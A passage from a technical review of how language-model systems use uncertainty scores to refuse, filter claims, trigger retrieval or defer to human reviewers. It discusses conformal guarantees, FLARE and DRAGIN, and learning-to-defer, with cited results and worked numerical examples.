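| Puzzles, 10% | 11% / 6.5% / 7.3% | 12% / 8.2% / 9.3% | 22% / 8.4% / 10.8% |
| Trivia, 10% | 100% / 0% / – | 65% / 7.1% / 20.5% | 54% / 6.2% / 13.6% |
| Trivia, 20% | 14% / 13.4% / 15.6% | 12% / 14.2% / 16.0% | 37% / 14.3% / 22.7% |

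Joint risk stayed below the target in every case. On the puzzles, using agreement between answers led to far fewer refusals than using log-probability, which depends heavily on length. On trivia, the result depended on the target. At a 10% target, using the match count meant refusing every question. This implies that wrong answers with unanimous support made up about a tenth of all questions or more, since no threshold on agreement can remove those errors without refusing everything.

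The correction matters most for small calibration sets. With 20 trivia questions for calibration, a 10% error target and log-probability as the score, a threshold chosen without the correction led to wrong answers on 14.0% of test questions. The correction reduced this to 4.3% but raised refusals from 31% to 69%. With 800 calibration questions, the two thresholds performed almost identically.

The guarantee also covers only the errors that the grader detects. For the puzzles, the model itself graded the answers, and a manual check of 100 answers found four mistakes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that measured error rates on the puzzles could be up to 5 percentage points too low. With a 5% target, the true joint risk could therefore be as high as 10%.

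### What the 5% refers to

Because refusals count as correct in the loss, the system can meet a joint-risk target by answering fewer questions. With a joint risk of 5%, 10% of the answers given can be wrong at 50% coverage, and 25% can be wrong at 20% coverage.

With the 10% target and the expected match count, the system answered only 35% of the trivia questions and got about one in five of those wrong. Gemini Pro had about the same error rate when it refused almost no questions, so refusing two thirds of them met the target without making the remaining answers any more reliable. Under the looser 20% target, a smaller share of the answers was wrong (16%), because the first refusals removed many errors and the later ones removed mostly correct answers.

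The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one, which may by chance contain unusually easy questions. With 500 questions, a 5% target and no tied scores, about 47% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true joint risk is above 5%. For one set in 20, the risk would be above about 6.7%. An operator who promises customers a 5% limit therefore has a nearly even chance of exceeding it, though usually by a small margin.

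### Stricter guarantees and their cost

Other methods keep the risk below the target for, say, 95% of calibration sets by replacing the measured error rate with an upper confidence bound. The simplest bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(20)/(2*n*)) to the measured rate. With *n* = 500 calibration questions, that is 5.5 percentage points, so the system could not meet a 5% target without refusing everything. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for error counts, is much tighter.

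A stricter guarantee can also limit selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that this is the more useful measure, because users can see whether the system has answered and want to know how far to trust the answer. Selective risk is harder to control because refusing a correct answer raises it. The proof above does not carry over, because it requires that refusals never increase the loss.

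Suppose a system answers 250 of 500 calibration questions and the target is 5%. The table shows how many wrong answers each guarantee allows. The last two numbers are calculated with Clopper–Pearson.

| Guarantee | Wrong answers allowed | Share of the 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint risk, on average over calibration sets | 24 | 9.6% |
| Joint risk, for 95% of calibration sets | 16 | 6.4% |
| Selective risk, for 95% of calibration sets | 6 | 2.4% |

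The selective-risk figure assumes that the operator fixed the threshold in advance. Trying many thresholds on the same data requires a further margin.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measured how much high-probability bounds on joint risk reduce coverage. On the puzzles, using the expected match count and a 5% target, the system refused every question when a general-purpose bound was calibrated on 900 questions. With 3,200 calibration questions, it refused 64%, compared with 33% under the average guarantee. Two sharper bounds appear to reduce coverage very little in their tables, but those figures are hard to trust. With only ten calibration questions and a 10% target, the system answered over 99% of the puzzles under one of these bounds, although the bound's formula would require refusing all of them.

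Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used Clopper–Pearson bounds to limit the error rate on answered questions to 10% on multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3-4B, which got 12.6% wrong when it answered every question, answered 85% of them under this limit. Llama-3.1-8B, which got 17.6% wrong without abstaining, answered 70%, and Gemma-3-4B, which got 22.3% wrong, answered 29%.

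The guarantee allowed the risk to exceed the limit in 5% of trials, but the measured risk exceeded it in 9% to 11%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sets, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for small samples. The more likely cause is that the method tested 100 thresholds on the same data and picked the loosest one that passed, without adding a margin for the repeated testing. The test halves were also small, so some measured rates would exceed the 10% limit by chance.

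Xu and colleagues take a different route. They choose the coverage first and then use Bayes' rule to work out how accurate the answers must be:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{P(\text{answered} \mid \text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{answered})}$$

If a model is right on 60% of questions and the system answers half of them, keeping 75% of the correct answers, then 0.75 × 0.60/0.50 = 90% of the answers given are correct. Conformal arguments bound the coverage (the share of questions answered) and the share of correct answers kept, but the method treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its exact overall accuracy. With 500 calibration questions, that accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the result is closer to a good estimate than a strict guarantee. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct,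 the best result among the methods compared.

### Why a weak detector still gets a guarantee

The proof of conformal risk control doesn't depend on the quality of the score. If the score is poor, the rule sets a high threshold and the system refuses more. Even random scores yield a valid bound on joint risk. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong, a system that answers a random quarter of the questions gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions.

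The table extends this example to better detectors, using the two-curve normal model from the earlier section on AUROC and assuming a large calibration set.

| AUROC | Questions refused | Joint risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 5% | 20.0% |
| 0.70 | 53% | 5% | 10.6% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 1.00 | 15% | 5% | 5.9% |

All four systems have the same guarantee, but one answers a quarter of the questions, while another answers 85% and has far fewer errors among its answers. The perfect detector still lets some errors through because the rule picks the lowest permitted threshold, which allows errors up to the full 5%.

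A limit on selective risk makes a weak detector easier to notice. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, random scores leave 20% of the given answers wrong at any threshold. The system can then meet a 5% target only by refusing every question. When Salem and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B's answer probabilities with a linear probe, coverage fell from 85% to 5%. The probe must have ranked wrong answers among those most likely to be correct, because a threshold uses only the order of the scores. Salem and colleagues instead attribute the drop to poorly calibrated confidence. On a harder exam, where Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B got more than 56% of the questions wrong, both models refused every question.

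A guarantee is therefore little use for comparing detectors. A buyer also needs to know the coverage, and the selective risk if the guarantee bounds only joint risk.

### Removing claims from long answers

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced a conformal method for removing doubtful claims from long answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on systems that give the model reference documents along with the question.

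A language model splits the answer into short claims, and a scorer rates how well the evidence supports each one. For every labelled calibration answer, the developer records the highest score of any false claim. A threshold at that score would remove every false claim from the answer. The developer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. With 500 answers and a target of 5%, this is the 476th, so at most 24 calibration answers keep a false claim, the same number as before. From each new answer, the system removes the claims that score at or below the threshold and joins the rest into a text.

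The guarantee is that at least 95% of the filtered answers contain no false claims. This is a strict standard for long answers. If errors were independent, an answer with 40 remaining claims would need an error rate of at most about 0.13% per claim to meet it. Suppose the false date in the lawyer's answer has a support score of 0.62 and the threshold is 0.70. The filter removes the date, but also every true statement that scores 0.70 or less.

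If the filter removes every claim, the empty answer still satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. An answer can also be correct but useless if the filter keeps a few trivial statements and removes the one the user asked for. For example, it might leave the lawyer with only the names of the parties.

Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. They tested biographies, mathematics problems and questions people had typed into Google. At high factuality targets, filtering removed a large share of the true claims with every scorer they compared. Larger models were not reliably better scorers. On biographies, a small classifier that compares each claim with the reference document matched or beat the language models, using about a thirtieth of the computation gpt-oss-20b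 needs for the same amount of text.

### Guarantees within groups

An error limit that holds across all users can hide a high error rate for some of them. If 90% of questions are everyday ones with a selective risk of 3%, and 10% are about court cases with a selective risk of 23%, the overall risk is 5%, even though lawyers asking about court cases face a risk of 23%.

Salem and colleagues give each group of questions its own threshold and divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the groups. If a question fails its group's threshold, the system tries the threshold of the broader group that contains it. The developer calibrates that broader threshold only on questions that the narrower groups left unanswered, because those tend to be harder.

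Splitting the allowed chance of failure among groups means each group needs more data. For a 10% limit on selective risk, a single group needs at least 29 answered calibration questions with no errors. With five groups, each needs at least 44.

The science questions had no subject labels, so Salem and colleagues grouped them as easy, medium or hard according to the model's own uncertainty. With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 9%. With the grouped method, neither exceeded it in any of 500 trials, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama and from 29% to 8% for Gemma.

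Separate thresholds also help when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. Qwen's selective risk exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with a single threshold and in none with separate thresholds. Grouping questions by the model's own uncertainty exaggerates this effect because the threshold uses the same score. When another model's score defined the groups, the risk still exceeded 10% in 31% of trials with a single threshold and in 2% with separate ones.

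Most of the improvement seems to come from refusing more. When Salem and colleagues tuned a single threshold to give the same coverage as the grouped method, it protected the worst-off group about equally well in five of six comparisons. The grouped method's advantage is that it uses calibration data to determine how many refusals are enough, which an operator would otherwise have to guess.

### Learning the threshold from user feedback

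All of these methods need a labelled calibration set. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) replaces this set with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that arrive while the system is in use. Its guarantee does not require exchangeability and holds even if an adversary picks each question after seeing how the system handled earlier ones.

The system keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. For every question, it draws a threshold at random according to the weights, then either shows the answer or replies that it does not know. The rating determines a loss, which is high for wrong answers and includes a small penalty for refusing. The system then lowers the weights of thresholds with high losses.

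The system can update many thresholds from one rating. If it shows an answer with confidence 0.8 and the user marks it as wrong, it would have shown the same answer at any threshold up to 0.8, so the loss applies to all of them. If the system refuses, it would also have refused at any threshold above the answer's confidence score. This makes learning much faster than updating only the chosen threshold.

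Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound on selective risk over the whole stream of questions. With 1,000 thresholds, 95% confidence and a system that answers everything, selective risk can exceed the target by at most about 12.9/√*T* after *T* questions. That is 7.5 percentage points after 30,000 questions, and it falls below 1 point only after about 1.7 million. The bound is looser when the system refuses more.

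The measured results were much better than this worst case, though not always within the target. In a simulated conversation with a target of 10%, GPT-5.4's selective risk reached about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without refusals. Lee and colleagues also mixed trivia with harder questions from Google searches. After 60,000 questions, selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions were from the harder set and 13.8% when four fifths were. In these streams, 16% to 21% of the answers to the harder questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for trivia. The guarantee covers the stream as a whole, so a group of harder questions within it can still have a high error rate.

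The ratings came from other language models, not from users. For the trivia and search questions, the rater was given the correct answer, and on a sample of about 4,300 responses its ratings matched human labels 92% of the time. Real users often ask because they don't know the answer. If the lawyer gives a thumbs-up to "March 2004", the method records a success and becomes more likely to show similar errors. The method therefore controls the rate of answers that users mark as wrong, which could be much lower than the rate of wrong answers.

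### Tests in which the guarantee failed

Errors in the calibration labels can make a system either too cautious or too lax. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 57%. With 10% flipped, it fell to 9%. Most answers were correct, so random flips mainly turned correct answers into apparent errors, which made the system too cautious. A grader that tends to accept wrong answers would make the system too lax and let the true risk exceed the limit with no visible sign.

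To test calibration on a different model's claims, Chen and colleagues filtered answers from Qwen3-4B with one filter calibrated on labelled claims written by GPT-4 and another calibrated on Qwen3-4B's own claims. With the GPT-4 claims, the share of answers free of false claims fell below the target for several scorers, especially at high targets and on mathematics. Some scorers that compare claims with the reference text still met the target, but they removed many more true claims, and their advantage did not hold consistently for two other models.

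Another test replaced some true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. The share of answers free of false claims dropped sharply as more claims were replaced. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left far fewer answers with any claims. The scorers could not distinguish the planted claims from true ones, so the filter had to remove both.

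Changes to how the operator runs a model can invalidate a threshold even when the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied changes to temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answers, and quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory.

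One study used prediction sets, an older form of conformal calibration in which the system returns a list of candidate answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Eight small models took a hard multiple-choice exam with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. When calibration used the same settings, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. Across eleven other combinations of calibration settings, the average was 63.9% and the lowest result was 50.8%. A low temperature moves probability towards the model's first choice, so a correct answer in second place can fall below a cutoff set at a higher temperature. The effect varied between models and datasets, and in some cases the lists contained the right answer more often than required.

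An operator who knows which settings the system may use can calibrate each one separately and apply the most cautious threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this restores the guarantee, though it makes the lists longer. A system that either gives one answer or refuses will instead refuse more often.

Recalibrating after a change also works. Salem and colleagues recalibrated each quantized model, and the average selective risk stayed below the 10% limit. When they changed the prompt so that Qwen reasoned step by step, selective risk rose to 20.3% with the old threshold. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

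People or programs that the operator does not control can also write part of a prompt. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that lists calibrated to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time after the prompt showed other agents unanimously supporting a wrong answer. An operator can recalibrate after rewriting its own instructions, but it cannot label a new calibration set for every conversation that might sway the model.

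## When should a flag trigger a search for evidence?

A flag should trigger a search when the evidence is likely to correct more errors than it introduces, by enough to justify the delay. The decision therefore depends on the quality of the sources as well as on the detector.

### FLARE: draft, check, search, rewrite

Most early systems that combined a language model with a search engine searched once, using the user's question, before the model wrote anything. For a long answer, that search may find an overview of the case but miss the date of one ruling. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which also searches while the model writes:

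1. The model drafts the next sentence without new evidence.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the sentence and moves on.
3. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a search query.
4. The system puts the documents it finds in front of the user's question, and the model writes the sentence again.

With θ at 0 the system never searches, and with θ at 1 it searches for every sentence. Suppose the draft is "The court ruled in March 2004", the model gave "04" a probability of 0.5, and θ is 0.6. The system searches because 0.5 is below θ, but a query that contains "2004" may return documents about something else that happened that year. FLARE therefore deletes the low-probability tokens from the query, or has another model write a question that the doubtful words would answer. The two kinds of query worked about equally well. On one dataset, accuracy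 was 48.8% when the system searched for the whole draft and 51.0% when it deleted the doubtful tokens first. If "March" is also wrong but the model was confident about it, that mistake stays in the query.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, a version of GPT-3.5 got 28.2% right without searching, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. On a set of yes/no questions that need common sense, a single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. Accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA levelled off once FLARE searched for more than about 60% of sentences, and accuracy on the yes/no questions fell beyond about 50%.

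### Changes to the trigger, the query and the timing

*DRAGIN* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024) changed both the trigger and the query. It scores each token by multiplying its entropy by the largest attention weight that any later token gives it (a measure of how much the later text draws on it). Function words such as "the" score 0. The system searches if a token's score passes a threshold. It builds the query from the earlier words that the flagged token drew on most, wherever they are in the text. In the lawyer's answer, these might include the parties' names from an earlier paragraph, which a query built from the latest sentence would lack.

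With Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, DRAGIN got 31.4% right, compared with 26.3% for a single search and 22.3% for no search. Su and colleagues' version of FLARE got only 18.0%, which was worse than not searching. They also tested DRAGIN's trigger and query separately. When every method used the last sentence as its query, DRAGIN's trigger scored 18.7% on a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 17.1% for searching at every sentence and 12.8% for FLARE's trigger. When every method used DRAGIN's trigger on HotpotQA, DRAGIN's query scored 31.4%, compared with 26.2% for FLARE's. Each change alone gained five to six points over FLARE's version, though the two tests used different datasets.

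*Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides once per question whether to search. The model drafts an answer, and the system searches if the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens exceeds a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.001, corresponds to a typical token probability of 99.9%, so the system searches unless the model is almost certain. When it searches, it runs one search with the question and another with a passage the model writes about the question, then keeps the documents that match both. Averaged over five datasets, Qwen2.5-72B answered 31.9% of questions correctly without searching, 38.8% when it always used ordinary search, and 40.3% with this method, which ran searches on 84% of questions. Without the trigger, the two-search method got 39.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the trigger changed the average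 by less than 0.1 points.

In *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang and Pei (2026) use a small network to read the model's activations and estimate whether entropy will pass a threshold within the next ten tokens. If so, the system starts searching early, while the model keeps writing. At high confidence, the warning comes about nine tokens ahead, which gives the search a little over 400 milliseconds. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, where "standard" is a system that stops writing for each search.

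| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Total time | Searches per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 32.8% | 41.2% | 2.3 s | 0 |
| Standard | 69.2% | 71.8% | 9.2 s | 86 |
| FLARE | 65.9% | 68.1% | 6.8 s | 71 |
| DRAGIN | 67.3% | 69.8% | 6.4 s | 64 |
| Prefetching | 68.7% | 70.9% | 5.2 s | 59 |

Each trigger was faster but slightly less accurate than the standard system. Prefetching saved 4.0 seconds, about 2.6 of them from searching in parallel, since the same system took 7.8 seconds when it had to wait for each search. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.81 for high entropy, not for error. About 39% of its triggers were false alarms, although the model later used most of what those searches found.

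Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) did not invent any of the main methods they tested, so their comparison in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* is more independent. They also used Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 questions from each dataset. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of searches per question.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
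| Never search | 63.6% / 0 | 44.6% / 0 | 31.8% / 0 |
| Always search once | 61.0% / 1 | 49.6% / 1 | 37.4% / 1 |
| FLARE | 64.8% / 1.4 | 45.0% / 2.1 | 42.4% / 2.9 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6% / 2.1 | 48.0% / 2.2 | 45.6% / 2.9 |
| Highest token entropy | 65.0% / 0.2 | 50.6% / 0.7 | 37.6% / 0.95 |

DRAGIN did best on the multi-step questions, but it ran the model almost six times per question. On TriviaQA, the simple entropy trigger came within two points of DRAGIN while running about a tenth as many searches. With 500 questions, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

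Searching helps this model on TriviaQA in one table but not in the other. Zhang and Pei counted only exact matches with the reference answer as correct and searched by meaning, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the reference and searched by keyword. An operator therefore can't rely on a published figure to tell how much searching will help, even if the figure is for the same model.

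### Why uncertainty is an imperfect trigger

Low token probability can reflect a harmless choice of wording, in which case a search is wasted. For example, a model may be unsure whether to write that a court "ruled", "held" or "decided", and retrieving a document won't settle the choice. DRAGIN's filter removes function words but not these verbs, so they can still trigger a search.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how well each trigger identified the questions the model got wrong without searching. Over six datasets, FLARE's AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.62 and DRAGIN's from 0.46 to 0.58, both close to chance. The average entropy of the answer did better, at 0.62 to 0.74. DRAGIN's good results on multi-step questions therefore probably depend a good deal on its queries and repeated searches, as well as on when it searches.

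*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that entropy peaks at the first token of an answer, and that entropy at this token separates correct answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer. The second and third tokens are much less informative. For short answers, a system could therefore decide whether to search after generating one token, which avoids drafting text it may discard.

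Confident errors raise no flag, so the system never searches for evidence against them, however good its sources are. Some flagged errors don't need a search. *HACK* separates questions that a model consistently gets wrong from those it answers correctly when asked directly but gets wrong under an equivalent prompt. In the second case, the model has the fact, so asking again more plainly might correct the error.

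A system can also decide when to search without measuring the model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that search when a question concerns a little-known person or thing, because models know less about those. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) compared triggers based on this kind of information from outside the model with triggers based on uncertainty scores. On every dataset, at least one external feature led to answers as accurate as those from the uncertainty triggers, with fewer model calls and slightly more searches. Combining the two brought no further gain, which suggests that they largely flag the same questions.

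### Errors repaired and errors introduced

Let *g* be the share of flagged wrong answers that a search repairs, and *h* the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. With base rate π, recall *r* and FPR *f*, the share of answers that end up wrong is

$$\pi - \pi r g + (1-\pi) f h$$

Suppose a detector with 72% recall and a 10% false positive rate checks 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. It flags 14.4 wrong answers and 8 correct ones. If a search repairs 60% of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 5% of the flagged correct ones, the system fixes 8.6 errors and introduces 0.4, leaving 11.8 wrong answers. Of these, the detector missed 5.6, and the search failed to repair another 5.8 that were flagged.

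The 60% and 5% are assumptions, but real rates can be calculated from figures that Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) report in *Know Before You Fetch*. They had two open Qwen3 models answer about 2,000 questions per test, first from memory and then with five passages. In some tests the passages came from a small pool supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer. In others the system had to search 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. Across seven tests, adding the passages corrected between 19% and 73% of the wrong answers and made between 7% and 36% of the correct ones wrong. The table applies some of these rates to the 100 answers above.

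| Source of the shares | Repaired | Spoiled | Still wrong, searching on flags | Still wrong, always searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 60% | 5% | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| TriviaQA, supplied passages, 8B model | 73% | 7% | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Natural Questions, supplied passages, 8B model | 58% | 9% | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia search, 8B model | 32% | 24% | 17.3 | 33.1 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia search, 32B model | 19% | 36% | 20.2 | 45.0 |

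The assumed shares are realistic for good sources but far too optimistic for poor ones. In the last row, searching on flags leaves slightly more errors than the 20 the system started with. The later columns are only illustrations, because these models got 46% to 76% of the questions wrong from memory, not 20%. The shares also cover all answers, not just flagged ones. The damage could be worse among flagged answers, because correct answers given with little confidence may be easier to overwrite.

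### Why the threshold can be lower than for refusals

A system that refuses flagged answers loses every correct answer it flags, 8 in this example. A system that searches loses 0.4 of them. It can therefore afford more false alarms. If an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, a search reduces the expected number of errors when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

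With the assumed shares, the limit is 7.7%. Under Chow's rule, by comparison, a system that loses 1 point for an error should refuse only when the chance of error is above 50%.

Under the normal model from the section on AUROC, lowering the threshold to an FPR of about 37%, where recall is about 94%, minimizes errors. The system then searches for evidence on 48 of the 100 answers instead of 22, and about 10 remain wrong instead of 12. If the system refused at that threshold instead of searching, it would withhold 30 correct answers.

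Poor sources remove this advantage. The limit rises from 7.7% to 43% with the 8B model's shares for TriviaQA and Wikipedia search, and to 66% with the shares in the last row of the table. Delay also raises the limit. If the operator considers one search as bad as *c* errors, the limit becomes (*h* + *c*)/(*g* + *h*). At the assumed shares, treating 20 searches as equivalent to one error doubles the limit to about 15%.

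In the lawyer's answer, 39 entities are correct and one is false, so the same detector would trigger an average of 4.6 searches, 3.9 of them for correct entities. Zhang and Pei put an external search at 100 to 500 milliseconds, so running the searches one after another would add about 0.5 to 2.3 seconds, plus the time for rewriting. With the assumed shares, the expected number of errors falls from 1 to 0.76. With the 8B model's shares for TriviaQA and Wikipedia search, it rises to about 1.7, because the system introduces more errors than it fixes.

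### Should the system always search?

If searches are unlimited, the simplest policy is to search for every question and drop the trigger. Dong and colleagues prove how much a trigger could add in that case. With a perfect trigger, the model would be right whenever either its answer from memory or its answer with retrieved passages is right. Its accuracy would therefore exceed that of never searching by the share of all questions where passages change a wrong answer to a right one, and that of always searching by the share where they change a right answer to a wrong one. The advantage over the better of those two policies equals the smaller share.

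On TriviaQA, the supplied passages repaired 33.7% of the 8B model's answers and spoiled 3.7%, so even a perfect trigger could add only 3.7 points over always retrieving. Wikipedia search repaired 14.7% and spoiled 13.2%, so a perfect trigger could add up to 13.2 points. With Wikipedia search, a real trigger scored 5.1 points higher than the best policy that ignored the question, when both were limited to an average of two passages per question. With the supplied passages, its gain was 1.1 points, and it scored 1.3 points lower than a system that could also read two or three passages for every question.

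A trigger also takes time, because the model has to draft an answer before the system can judge it. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with supplied passages, the draft took 107 milliseconds, while searching and answering from one passage took 146, so a trigger saves time only if it skips the search for more than 73% of questions. That threshold was between 79% and 96% for the other tests, but between 39% and 67% when the alternative was reading five passages. The detector in the worked example leaves 78% of answers unflagged, so it would save time in some of these settings and add time in others. When Dong and colleagues gave both policies the same total time, the trigger still did better in three of the seven tests, all with Wikipedia search. Under exact-match scoring, one of those gains had mostly disappeared even before they counted the time for the draft.

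*To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (Dhole, 2025) tests search triggers that compare several sampled answers in a FLARE-style system. On 75 multi-step questions, always searching scored 0.58 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, using 4.6 searches per question. The best trigger scored 0.56 with 2.2 searches. The same trigger had scored higher than always searching in a 25-question pilot, so the sample is too small to establish which scores better. Dhole concludes that always searching may be preferable when search is lightweight, since these triggers need several extra runs of the model.

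The evidence favours searching every time, with a small fixed number of passages, when the sources are good and search is fast. A trigger is worth having when searches are slow or expensive, or when the model often answers better from memory than from search results. Better answers from memory become more likely as models improve. On TriviaQA, always searching lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 68.2% from memory to 61.6% with five Wikipedia passages. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, which may answer more questions correctly from memory but may also be better at ignoring bad passages.

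For long answers, an operator can combine the two policies by searching once with the user's question and again for any detail that is still flagged. The first search might return the judgment, and later searches would cover only what it leaves out.

### When the flag persists after the search

The system should score the rewritten sentence again, but a flag that disappears is only weak evidence that the date is now right. According to *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), uncertainty can reveal an unsupported detail when the retrieved text is adequate, because the model finds that detail hard to predict from the evidence. When the text is incomplete, the model may fall back on memory and repeat its error, assigning it high probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* adds that standard scores may fail to rise even when the evidence contradicts the answer.

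A more direct check is to compare the rewritten sentence with the passages, using the kind of classifier described earlier for uploaded documents. If a reliable passage gives the date, the system can keep it and cite the passage, even if the uncertainty score is still high. If a passage contradicts the date, the model should rewrite the sentence once more. If no passage mentions the date, it is reasonable to search again with a different query, such as a plain question instead of the edited draft. If the sources disagree with each other, the system can report both dates and the source of each, since more searching may only add to the conflict.

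After one or two failed searches, the system should stop and treat the claim as unverified. In the worked example, 6.2 of the 22.4 flagged answers (28%) are still wrong after the search, compared with 7% of the unflagged ones. This exceeds Chow's limit, which is 25% at a penalty of 3 points per error, so the system should withhold flagged answers that it could not confirm, omit the doubtful detail, or pass the case to a person. The operator needs new labelled examples to set this second threshold for use after a search, because the detector's original recall and FPR apply to text that the model wrote without evidence.

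## When should a flag send the case to a person?

A flag should send a case to a person when that person would probably do better on it than the model, by enough to justify the time. The flag estimates only how likely the model is to be wrong. The decision also depends on how likely the reviewer is to be wrong, which varies from case to case and rises when reviewers are tired or have a convincing draft in front of them.

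### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Early methods for passing on doubtful cases depended only on the model. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed also considering how well the person would do, and called this learning to defer. In one of its examples, a model is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor who receives its doubtful cases is even worse, so the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

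Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule that minimises errors. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is wrong and *q* the probability that the reviewer's would be. The system should defer when *q* is no greater than *p*. If a review also has a cost *c*, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error, the system should defer only if

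$$p > q + c$$

Suppose a colleague could check two dates for the lawyer. The first comes from a tribunal whose files are closed, so the colleague would have to guess and has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 40% for the model. The second comes from a published judgment, which the colleague can look up with a 2% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for the model. Leaving both dates with the model gives 0.60 expected errors. Deferring only the judgment date lowers this to 0.42, while deferring only the tribunal date raises it to 0.70, even though the model is less certain about that date.

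Madras and colleagues prove that ordinary rejection, the setting of Chow's rule, is the special case of deferral in which the person does equally well on every input. A single threshold on the flag is enough in that setting, but it goes wrong when the inputs that are hard for the model are also hard for the reviewer, which is common with obscure facts.

To estimate *q*, a developer needs records of what reviewers decided on cases with known answers. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to a classifier's list of possible outputs and reward that output in training whenever the expert was right. If the best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the expert a 90% chance, the ideal outputs are 0.6/1.9 = 0.32 for the answer and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for deferral, so the classifier defers. A classifier trained this way can also specialise in the cases the expert finds hard. For an already trained language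 model, a developer can instead fit separate estimates of the model's and the reviewer's errors, then compare them.

When several experts are available, the case should go to the one most likely to be right, if that person is more likely to be right than the model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that some training methods fail to do this. One rewards only the top-scoring expert among those who were right, which lowers the others' scores and can exclude a specialist who is rarely needed. The paper recommends a separate estimate for each expert.

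Collecting the records is expensive because standard training needs every expert's answer to every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of those answers. Its budget limits how many questions experts are asked during training, but not their daily workload afterwards.

### Handing over part of a text

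Nearly all of this work is about choosing one label for each case. But in a long answer, the reviewer's time is better spent on the doubtful parts. With the probe described earlier, a colleague checking the lawyer's answer would look up four or five entities instead of forty.

Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, tested two kinds of partial deferral. In token-level deferral, the expert supplies single tokens and the first model continues from each one. In one-time deferral, the expert takes over at a chosen point and writes the rest. One-time deferral suits a text in which later statements depend on an early one, as when an appeal deadline is counted from a doubtful date.

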